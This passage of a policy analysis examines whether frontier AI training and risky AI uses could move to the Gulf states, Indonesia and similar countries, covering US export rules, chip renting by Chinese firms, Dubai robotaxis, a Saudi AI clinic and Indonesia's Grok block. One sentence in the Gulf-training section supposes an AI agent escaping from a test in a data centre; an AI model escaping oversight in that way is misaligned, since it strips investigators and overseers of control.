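The United States went much further for the UAE on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies import advanced AI chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to Freifeld's Reuters report, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).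 Saudi Arabia did not get the same status, so HUMAIN still appears to need licences.

The rule contains several safeguards. Every final user of a licence-free shipment must be on the approved list, and officials judge new applicants on American security interests and their compliance record. An American export control officer works in the UAE. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the department renews them, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, and under the rule the two companies are expected to become American by then. Their legal home may therefore move from a growth-driven state to the United States, the opposite of the move to havens that some people fear.

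The published conditions deal with who holds the chips and whether they could leak to China. The wider bargain has the same focus, since the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. The rule's explanation does not require any developer to test a model, report an accident or keep people in control of a system. The older bans on helping to make weapons still apply, so nobody may knowingly use the chips to design a pathogen, but they do not clearly cover a developer whose model might help somebody else do so.

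The political argument has also been about security. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that technology might reach China and that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump cryptocurrency company.

Security conditions can make AI safer by accident, since protecting a dangerous model from Chinese spies also protects it from other thieves. The Commerce Department could easily go further and require every company on the approved list to run the same safety tests in Abu Dhabi as in the United States, and the UAE could make those tests a condition of connecting to its grid.

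### Why an American company probably could not leave

An American frontier developer might try to escape a strict new law at home by moving to Riyadh. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the American AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the best case that this would fail. A company that kept using American cloud services would still be within the US government's reach, so to escape it would have to move its chips, staff, money and trade secrets.

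The US president already has the legal powers to block such a move. Shipping a controlled chip abroad counts as an export even if its ownership doesn't change, and the president can tighten export rules without a vote in Congress. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 also allows a president to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Managers who defied such orders could go to prison.

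A frontier developer could not move its training to these countries in secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know, and the developer would need to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time.

Leaving without the American assets would ruin the company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, and the US government could press chip makers not to supply replacements. Any bank that wants American business would have to refuse the company as a customer. Its researchers' knowledge alone would probably not be enough for it to catch up.

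The Supreme Court ruled in early 2026 that the emergency powers law did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, but Redwood points out that tariffs are taxes, while the law was written for freezing assets. Another weakness is the law's exemption for "informational materials", which helped TikTok win in court in 2020. A company might claim that exemption for research papers or even a model's weights. The exemption would do little to protect chips, salaries or bank accounts, and export controls might separately cover the weights.

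Redwood's case depends more on whether the US government would want to stop a company from leaving than on the law. It probably would, and strongly, because both parties treat the American lead in AI as a matter of national security. Redwood also considers companies that leave because of safety legislation. A government that had just restricted dangerous AI at home would have strong reason to stop a company from building it in Riyadh.

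If Redwood is right, American developers also cannot credibly threaten to leave when Congress or a state considers a safety law. That would weaken the warnings Abiri collected, at least those about a frontier developer moving its whole business. A company can still threaten to build its next data centre elsewhere.

### Leicht on attracting a laboratory

Leicht reaches a similar conclusion from the host's side. He wrote in early 2026, after the Pentagon had moved to bar Anthropic from defence contracts and some Europeans hoped the company might relocate. He describes frontier developers as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute" and notes that the EU's public AI computers have roughly 57,000 chips in total. He adds that a stock market listing would raise far more money in America than in Europe. A public offer to host a developer would not even give it bargaining power, because the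 American government knows the developer cannot leave, and the developer would have to reject the offer loudly to avoid retaliation.

Leicht was writing about Europe and Canada. The Gulf states differ in that they are building gigawatt sites and their funds could replace some of the American capital. Regional funds were reportedly discussing a share of a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI in November (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). But Leicht's point about retaliation applies more strongly to the Gulf states, because they import their chips on American terms. If Abu Dhabi tried to take OpenAI away from the United States, it could lose the licence-free imports on which its whole plan depends.

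Leicht does think middle powers can gradually attract a share of a developer's work. He suggests government contracts, investment by state funds and quick permits for power plants and data centres, all presented to Washington as support for American companies. Abu Dhabi is already doing much of this, and OpenAI has signed agreements there covering energy, investment and public services. However, Leicht had allied democracies in mind, partly because they could act as a check on a badly behaved American government. Abu Dhabi is a poor candidate for that role because an Emirati royal who is also the national security adviser controls G42.

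### Training abroad without leaving

Redwood's argument is weaker for a company that stays American and moves only its training to the Gulf. Such a company does not need to smuggle chips or hide money, and the July rule lets it import chips into the UAE without a licence.

Redwood addresses the looser chip sales by arguing that exports benefit American chip makers, spread American technology, and can be cut off later if AI becomes more dangerous, whereas nobody can easily force a company that has left to come back. The last reason is only partly convincing, because the government can stop new shipments, but chips already installed in Abu Dhabi would keep working for years.

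Several things still favour training in the United States. Even if G42 finished the whole gigawatt, Stargate UAE would have less than half the capacity of Amazon's campus for Anthropic. Its declared purpose is also inference, which means running a finished model for users and does not need one huge cluster. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has described it as enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. But the same chips can also train models, and a company short of power in the United States might use them for that.

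A developer would currently escape little regulation by moving training to these countries. The United States has no federal law on training frontier models, and California's 2025 law places its duties on the developer rather than the data centre. The EU's rules on general-purpose models apply to any that a company offers in Europe, wherever they were trained. E in the haven inequality would therefore be close to zero, and the reasons for training in the Gulf would be cheap power, local funding and spare capacity.

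Oversight could still be weaker. If an AI agent escaped from a test in an Abu Dhabi data centre, American investigators would need Emirati permission to examine the machines, and no Emirati law would require anyone to tell them what had happened. If the Saudi hub draft came into force, it would complicate matters further by adding a third country's law.

### A ban in Washington

Proposals in Congress could completely change the value of E. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain warning signs of such abilities, and it would pause advanced development. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better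 AI. Neither proposal is law, but under either one, a developer that stayed in the United States could lose most of its frontier work.

Whether such a ban would apply to work done abroad depends on its wording. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Under a ban on training certain systems "in the United States", OpenAI or xAI could still run that training in Abu Dhabi, on chips they can import without a licence.

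Congress could close that gap with one clause covering American companies and citizens wherever they work. American export rules similarly restrict what Americans may do to support certain foreign missile programmes. The Commerce Department could also take a company off the approved list. The clause would stop American companies from using the Gulf to avoid the ban, but it would not bind an Emirati developer with no American staff. Washington would then have to influence that developer mainly through its control over new chips.

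### Chinese companies and rented chips

In the clearest case of developers using one of the five countries to get around a restriction, Chinese companies used Indonesia to avoid American chip controls, and AI safety rules had little to do with their decision.

American rules require a licence to send the best AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if it receives them in another country. Guidance in May 2026 confirmed this, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. For a long time, Chinese developers could get around the rule by renting chips over the internet, for example from an Indonesian data centre that had bought them legally. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta this way.

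A year later the United States announced a rule restricting such remote access. Within days Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $150 million would have bought 50 million chip-hours. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, as in the Gulf estimate, the total would have been about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a model above South Korea's threshold. Moonshot may have wanted the chips partly to serve users.

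Nvidia then asked its manufacturing partners to hold back servers for Indonesia and three other Southeast Asian countries, Almira reported on 27 November in *Nvidia Tahan Pengiriman Server Chip ke RI dan 3 Negara ASEAN* (2026). Chinese internet companies had been building data centres in the region for two years, and Yicai Global expects the boom to slow (*SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026).

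Outright smuggling is harder to measure. Indonesian police, acting on an FBI request, searched a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, for Nvidia chips and found empty server racks (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The chips may never have reached Indonesia, or somebody may have moved them. The empty racks are consistent with either, and they show that a data centre's paperwork can prove little.

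Indonesia's AI rules played no part in this. Even if the president had signed the draft regulations, they would not have required Moonshot to disclose what it was training in the country. The government still has a reason to care, because the held-back servers threaten its plan to more than double Indonesia's data centre capacity. A register of large customers and their true owners would help the government persuade the United States to resume shipments, and would give Indonesian officials their first information on who trains models there.

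### How likely each route is

These are judgements for the period to the end of 2028:

| Route | Likelihood | What would make it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| An American frontier developer moves its home and its chips to one of the five countries | Very unlikely | A government in Washington that no longer minded losing a developer, or a good supply of chips from outside American control |
| An American developer stays American but does a large part of its frontier training in the Gulf | Possible | Power shortages in the United States, a completed Stargate UAE, or an American ban that covers only domestic work |
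| A Gulf state trains its own frontier model | Unlikely, though a capable model some way behind the frontier is likely | Leaked trade secrets, or a very strong open Chinese model to build on |
| A Chinese developer trains on rented American chips in Southeast Asia | Already attempted; less likely on a large scale since November 2026 | Weak enforcement of the remote-access rule, smuggling, or Chinese-made chips in the region's data centres |

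The scenario that matters most for safety is an American developer training in the Gulf, because that is the most likely way for a true frontier model to be trained in one of these countries. The odds of this could change quickly. A lasting ceasefire, or one carelessly worded phrase in an American statute, might do more to move training to Abu Dhabi than any change in Emirati AI law.

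## Could risky uses of AI move to these countries?

A company can sell an AI product in Abu Dhabi through a website or a local distributor, whereas training a frontier model there requires a finished data centre, approved chips and billions of dollars. Risky uses can therefore spread to countries with weak rules without any company relocating.

When a company starts selling in another country without moving there, almost every term on the right of the haven inequality is close to zero. The maker of the triage software keeps its office, staff, investors and European customers, so even a small saving is worth having. Once the EU's high-risk duties start, it sells the software in Lyon with all the required tests and documents, and in Riyadh with whatever the hospital asks for. Whether patients in Riyadh are less safe depends on how much of the protection is built into the software itself.

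### Do European rules travel with the model?

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguished two ways EU rules might spread. Companies could choose to follow them outside Europe, or other governments could copy them.

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, doubts that companies will follow EU rules worldwide for most AI. Schwab and colleagues report that in April 2026 he compared AI with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR required companies to rebuild their data systems, and a second, weaker system for other countries would only have added cost. With AI, companies can use the same model everywhere and vary the risk assessments and disclosures by market. Building the model is the expensive part, so keeping two sets of paperwork is cheap. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because EU rules may eventually require changes to the models themselves.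 Even then, the EU would have to settle its requirements early enough to influence developers.

By contrast, M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research programme, argued in October 2025 that companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models would apply its safety measures everywhere, because the measures apply to the model and customising a model for each market is costly.

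A later decision by Anthropic gives some support to Iradukunda's view. According to *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, Anthropic puts a hidden watermark in the text that its models write worldwide, and explicitly linked this decision to the AI Act. The firm adds that the reason may be partly practical, because running separate models by region takes a great deal of computing power. The watermark gives customers in Indonesia a safeguard that no Indonesian law requires.

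But the social network X did the reverse in January 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. X said it would block such images of real people where they are illegal. A filter in front of a model only needs the user's country, so Iradukunda's argument about cost is much weaker for filters than for changes to the model.

It doesn't apply at all to protections that depend on other people. European inspectors' right to see training data and providers' duty to report deaths apply only in Europe. For hospital software, these protections may matter more than anything inside the model.

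The EU's new powers should make the dispute easier to settle. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the Commission makes a developer change a model, researchers can check whether users in Delhi get the changed version.

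Company disclosures show only a little voluntary spread of the EU AI Act beyond Europe so far. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Only 13 percent had a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53 percent cited the Act, and 47 percent of the companies citing it had headquarters outside the EU. That is about 96 companies, or 3 percent of the sample. Hajdari describes the non-EU companies as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, but it does bind those that sell AI in Europe. A company that cites the Act because of its European customers may still offer weaker protections in Saudi Arabia.

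Governments have copied the Act less than its drafters hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the most notable imitator and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, though Vietnam now clearly belongs on the list. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks "experimentalist governance", in which countries try their own versions and learn from one another, describes the Act's influence abroad better than the Brussels effect does.

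European evaluation reports would be easier for other countries to use if they followed a common format. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) proposed a standard summary of each model evaluation, stating the version tested, the testers' access, the methods used and the hazards covered. This would help any ministry that asks for evidence of testing before it buys. Christoph expects some countries with industrial ambitions to prefer their own checks, even at a higher price, because running them builds local expertise. All five growth-driven states have such ambitions.

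### Driverless taxis in Dubai

Dubai's driverless taxis are the best-documented case of a risky product arriving early. In August 2026 Uber began offering rides there in Baidu's Apollo Go cars, at first in the districts of Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim (Cabral, *Uber and Baidu start driverless taxi service in Dubai*, 2026). The cars are fully driverless (Leggett, *Uber launches Baidu’s fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai*, 2026). In November Uber committed $50 million to expand, with driverless rides due in the city centre and the financial zone by 2027 (The National, *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services across Dubai by 2027*, 2026).

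Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority licenses the cars under the emirate's 2023 law on autonomous vehicles. The inspection company Dekra will help by running a new test centre for its first three years (The National, *Dubai unveils advanced testing ground to prepare autonomous vehicles for the roads*, 2026). Dubai unveiled the centre on 27 September, about five weeks after Uber's service started, so the first cars on that service must have qualified some other way.

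By August, Dubai's robotaxis had driven more than 4 million kilometres and completed 7,613 customer trips, according to Emarat Al Youm's *مركبات الأجرة ذاتية القيادة «روبوتاكسي» تقطع 4 ملايين كيلومتر* (2026). That is about 525 kilometres per trip, so the cars covered nearly all of the distance without a paying passenger. This counts in Dubai's favour because it suggests long testing before wide public use. Al Bayan reports that 97 percent of customers were satisfied, but passengers can judge comfort far better than they can judge the risk of a rare crash.

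Four million kilometres is too short a distance to show much about the risk of deaths. The American rate of roughly 0.8 road deaths per 100 million kilometres would produce about 0.03 deaths over Dubai's total. The cars would have to travel around 375 million kilometres without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe as American drivers. Injuries and minor collisions are much more common, so data on them would reveal problems sooner. American regulators publish crash reports for driverless cars, but Dubai does not appear to have published any accident figures.

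Robotaxis are a weak example of a haven, because driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in American and Chinese cities, including Baidu's in Wuhan. Europe moved more slowly, mainly because of its vehicle rules rather than the AI Act. Those rules had capped EU approvals of fully automated cars at 1,500 of each type a year. Abu Dhabi introduced robotaxis under the UAE's temporary licences. Saudi Arabia began more cautiously, with a safety officer in each car during the Riyadh trial that started in July 2025.

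### AI doctors and visa X-rays

A clinic in eastern Saudi Arabia comes closer to being a risky use of AI that moved to one of these countries. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that Synyi AI, a Shanghai company, had opened a trial clinic in Al-Ahsa with a Saudi hospital group. Patients described their symptoms to an AI "doctor" on a tablet. It asked questions, studied the results of tests that human assistants carried out, and wrote a treatment plan. A human doctor then reviewed and signed the plan without seeing the patient, although doctors were on hand for emergencies. The trial covered about 30 respiratory illnesses.

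Synyi said that its error rate in earlier testing was below 0.3 percent. Only a few dozen patients had used the clinic by then, far too few to check that figure. If the clinic had seen 50 patients without a mistake, the true error rate could still have been as high as 6 percent.

It is hard to say whether Synyi went abroad to escape regulation. Chinese rules on online medicine forbid AI to stand in for a doctor or generate prescriptions automatically, but they may not cover a clinic that patients visit, and the Saudi doctor's signature might have satisfied them anyway. Saudi Arabia also regulates diagnostic AI, which its food and drug regulator treats as a medical device that needs approval. Synyi planned to submit the trial's data and expected a decision within 18 months, or by about November 2026. It is unclear whether the regulator granted approval.

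The doctor's signature is the main safeguard, and it has the same weakness as the loan officer's signature in Vietnam. A doctor who reads a treatment plan for a sore throat without having met the patient can catch a wrong dose but not a symptom that the AI never asked about.

Health authorities in the UAE have used AI to help read chest X-rays from the medical tests that foreigners must pass to get a residence visa. Such software can find tuberculosis that a tired radiologist misses. But applicants cannot choose a clinic that doesn't use it, and a false alarm could delay a visa or lead to someone losing a job. Screening a population of migrant workers also gives the software's supplier excellent data, and the workers have very little say in it.

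The clearest legal gap is in software that infers pupils' emotions, which the EU bans in schools and Vietnam allows. The AI Act does not ban exporting it, so a company in Lyon could develop it for schools in Hanoi without breaking European law, though no company is known to have done so.

### El Salvador's offer to developers

El Salvador, which is not one of the five, made the most open bid for AI developers. In February 2025 its parliament passed a law to promote AI. The law set up a national AI agency and protects developers, including those who publish open models, from liability when other people misuse their work. An earlier law, from 2023, exempts technology companies from taxes for 15 years.

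Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, an advocacy article from July 2025, approvingly calls El Salvador, the UAE, Singapore and Estonia "flags of convenience" for AI. The list is based mostly on low taxes and easy company registration, and Estonia, as an EU member, has to apply the AI Act.

Companies have come to El Salvador as suppliers, but no well-known developer appears to have moved its model training there. In November 2025 the government launched a medical app built with Google, and in December xAI agreed to bring Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools.

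The liability shield explains part of this. It binds Salvadoran courts, but someone harmed in California can still sue there under Californian law and, if they win, collect from whatever the developer owns in the state. The shield most helps developers whose victims live in El Salvador or who have no assets elsewhere. A small company that publishes an open model for making fake pornography would be much more likely than Google to have no assets outside El Salvador.

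### Indonesia's block on Grok

On 10 January 2026, a few weeks after El Salvador chose Grok for its schools, Indonesia's communications ministry temporarily blocked the chatbot because people were using it to make sexual images of women and children without consent (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). The headline of the Reuters story quotes the stated reason, a "serious violation of human rights and dignity" (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia blocked Grok a day later.

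Indonesia announced on 1 February that Grok could return, so the ban lasted about three weeks (The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026)). X Corp had first sent the minister a written commitment to stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and enforcement, and a plan for responding to incidents (MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026)). Alexander Sabar, the responsible official, called the return conditional (ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*), and the ministry can review it at any time (VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*). Sabar warned that the ministry "will not hesitate" to reimpose the ban, according to Marketing-Interactive.

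Malaysia restored access sooner, after nearly two weeks. Its regulator said X had added preventive measures but did not say which ones, according to The Jakarta Post.

The block is evidence that Indonesia will not accept every use of AI to please foreign investors. Its effect on Grok is harder to judge, because X announced its new limits on images while the block was in force but after regulators in Britain and California had also opened investigations. The terms of Grok's return depend heavily on X's promises. The ministry says it will keep verifying them, but it would learn more by publishing the commitment and paying outside testers to try to break the safeguards.

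### Strict where the harm is visible

The Grok case fits a wider pattern of these governments acting fastest on content. Saudi law allows up to five years in prison for online material that offends public order or religious values. The UAE's media regulator warned in 2025 against using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without approval. India gives platforms hours to remove some posts, and Vietnam bans fake content that could seriously endanger social order. But outside Dubai's financial zone, none of the five has a binding AI-specific rule that requires private employers to test software before using it to reject job applicants.

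These states are also strict about some risks other than speech, so calling them strict on speech and lenient on safety would be too simple. Indonesia blocked an app over eye scans, SDAIA has enforced data protection law, and Dubai's robotaxis drove a long way before they carried many people. All these cases involve harm that the public would notice and blame on the government. People would quickly notice a faked video of a minister or a robotaxi that hit a child, but if a recruitment program wrongly rejected one woman in ten, even the women themselves might never find out.

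The difference arises partly because ministries could already block websites and license cars, but few had the authority or staff to inspect recruitment software. However, the UAE and Saudi Arabia can pass a law by decree, so the lack of a rule there is at least partly a choice.

If this reading is right, the uses most likely to concentrate in growth-driven states are those that institutions buy and that attract little public attention, such as recruitment, tenant screening, monitoring of workers and pupils, and ranking of patients. A fake pornography business would struggle to operate openly in Jakarta or Riyadh, despite the weak AI laws there.

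### Do strict rules delay launches?

Developers do report delays in Europe. An opinion piece from the FII Institute (2026), a Saudi foundation that promotes investment, cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 percent of developers in the EU and the UK had delayed a launch, a third had removed features to comply with rules, and 60 percent reported late access to frontier models. The institute also says that the largest provider of open models held back European releases in 2024 and 2025. The provider is evidently Meta, whose licences for some Llama models excluded users based in the EU.

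These figures cannot isolate the effect of the AI Act. The Act does not apply inside the UK, and Meta's dispute with European regulators was largely about data protection. One reply, reported in the EU AI Act Newsletter, is that the Act can hardly explain Europe's lag in AI when many of its provisions have yet to take effect. The high-risk duties have been postponed and are still not in effect. Companies may have delayed products because they expected the rules, but a survey of their own explanations can't separate that from other causes, and firms that want lighter rules have a reason to blame the rules.

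In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment in AI. Those costs give a company a reason to sell less in Europe, but moving to Dubai would not remove them.

There is better evidence on the effects of the GDPR. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Strict AI rules could plausibly have a similarly large effect. But the study counted apps that developers withdrew or never built, and it gives no reason to think that the developers moved to countries with weaker laws.

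No comparable study appears to show AI investment moving to any of the five countries because of their rules. The survey evidence is consistent with the narrower claim that some products will reach the Gulf before they reach Europe.

### Residents as the test population

Being first can help or hurt the people concerned. Suppose the triage software launches in Riyadh a year before Lyon, and the company uses the first year's mistakes to improve it. The table gives missed heart attacks for every 10,000 patients who have one:

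| | Software better than nurses | Software worse than nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 100 | 100 |
| Riyadh, first year | 50 | 200 |
| Lyon, a year later, after the fix | 25 | 25 |

In the first case, Riyadh gains from the early launch, and a rule that delayed it would have led to more deaths. In the second, the launch doubles the number of missed heart attacks. Lyon does well in both cases because it benefits from what the company learned from Riyadh's patients. The company cannot know in advance which case applies, and it can find out at much less risk to patients through a small, closely supervised trial than through a national launch.

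Early results may also not hold elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that many harms come from how a system interacts with local institutions and society, and cannot be found in the code alone. Software that is safe in a Riyadh hospital with plenty of specialists could be dangerous in a rural Indonesian clinic where the only nurse has nobody to ask when the software's ranking looks wrong.

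Medical research has faced this problem before. In 1996 the drug company Pfizer tested an antibiotic on children in Kano, Nigeria, during a meningitis epidemic. Eleven of the 200 children died, and families said that nobody had properly told them it was an experiment. The company denied that its drug caused the deaths and in 2009 agreed to a $75 million settlement with Kano State. The World Medical Association's research ethics code requires informed consent and says vulnerable groups should stand to benefit from research done on them.

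Such rules don't cover ordinary product launches, which aren't classed as research. A patient in Al-Ahsa knew that the doctor on the tablet was an AI, but a visa applicant may not know that software read the X-ray. About nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, who cannot vote for anyone who might change the rules. They may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, which makes a long lawsuit difficult.

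Vietnam's rule that deployers pay for harm from high-risk systems gives its residents some protection, though not from the triage software, which is not on the high-risk list. A host government could do more by treating a product's first launch anywhere in the world as a trial. It could require the company to tell people that they are among the first users, report errors publicly and carry insurance against them. The company would keep its early market, and the next country to buy the product would learn from the results.
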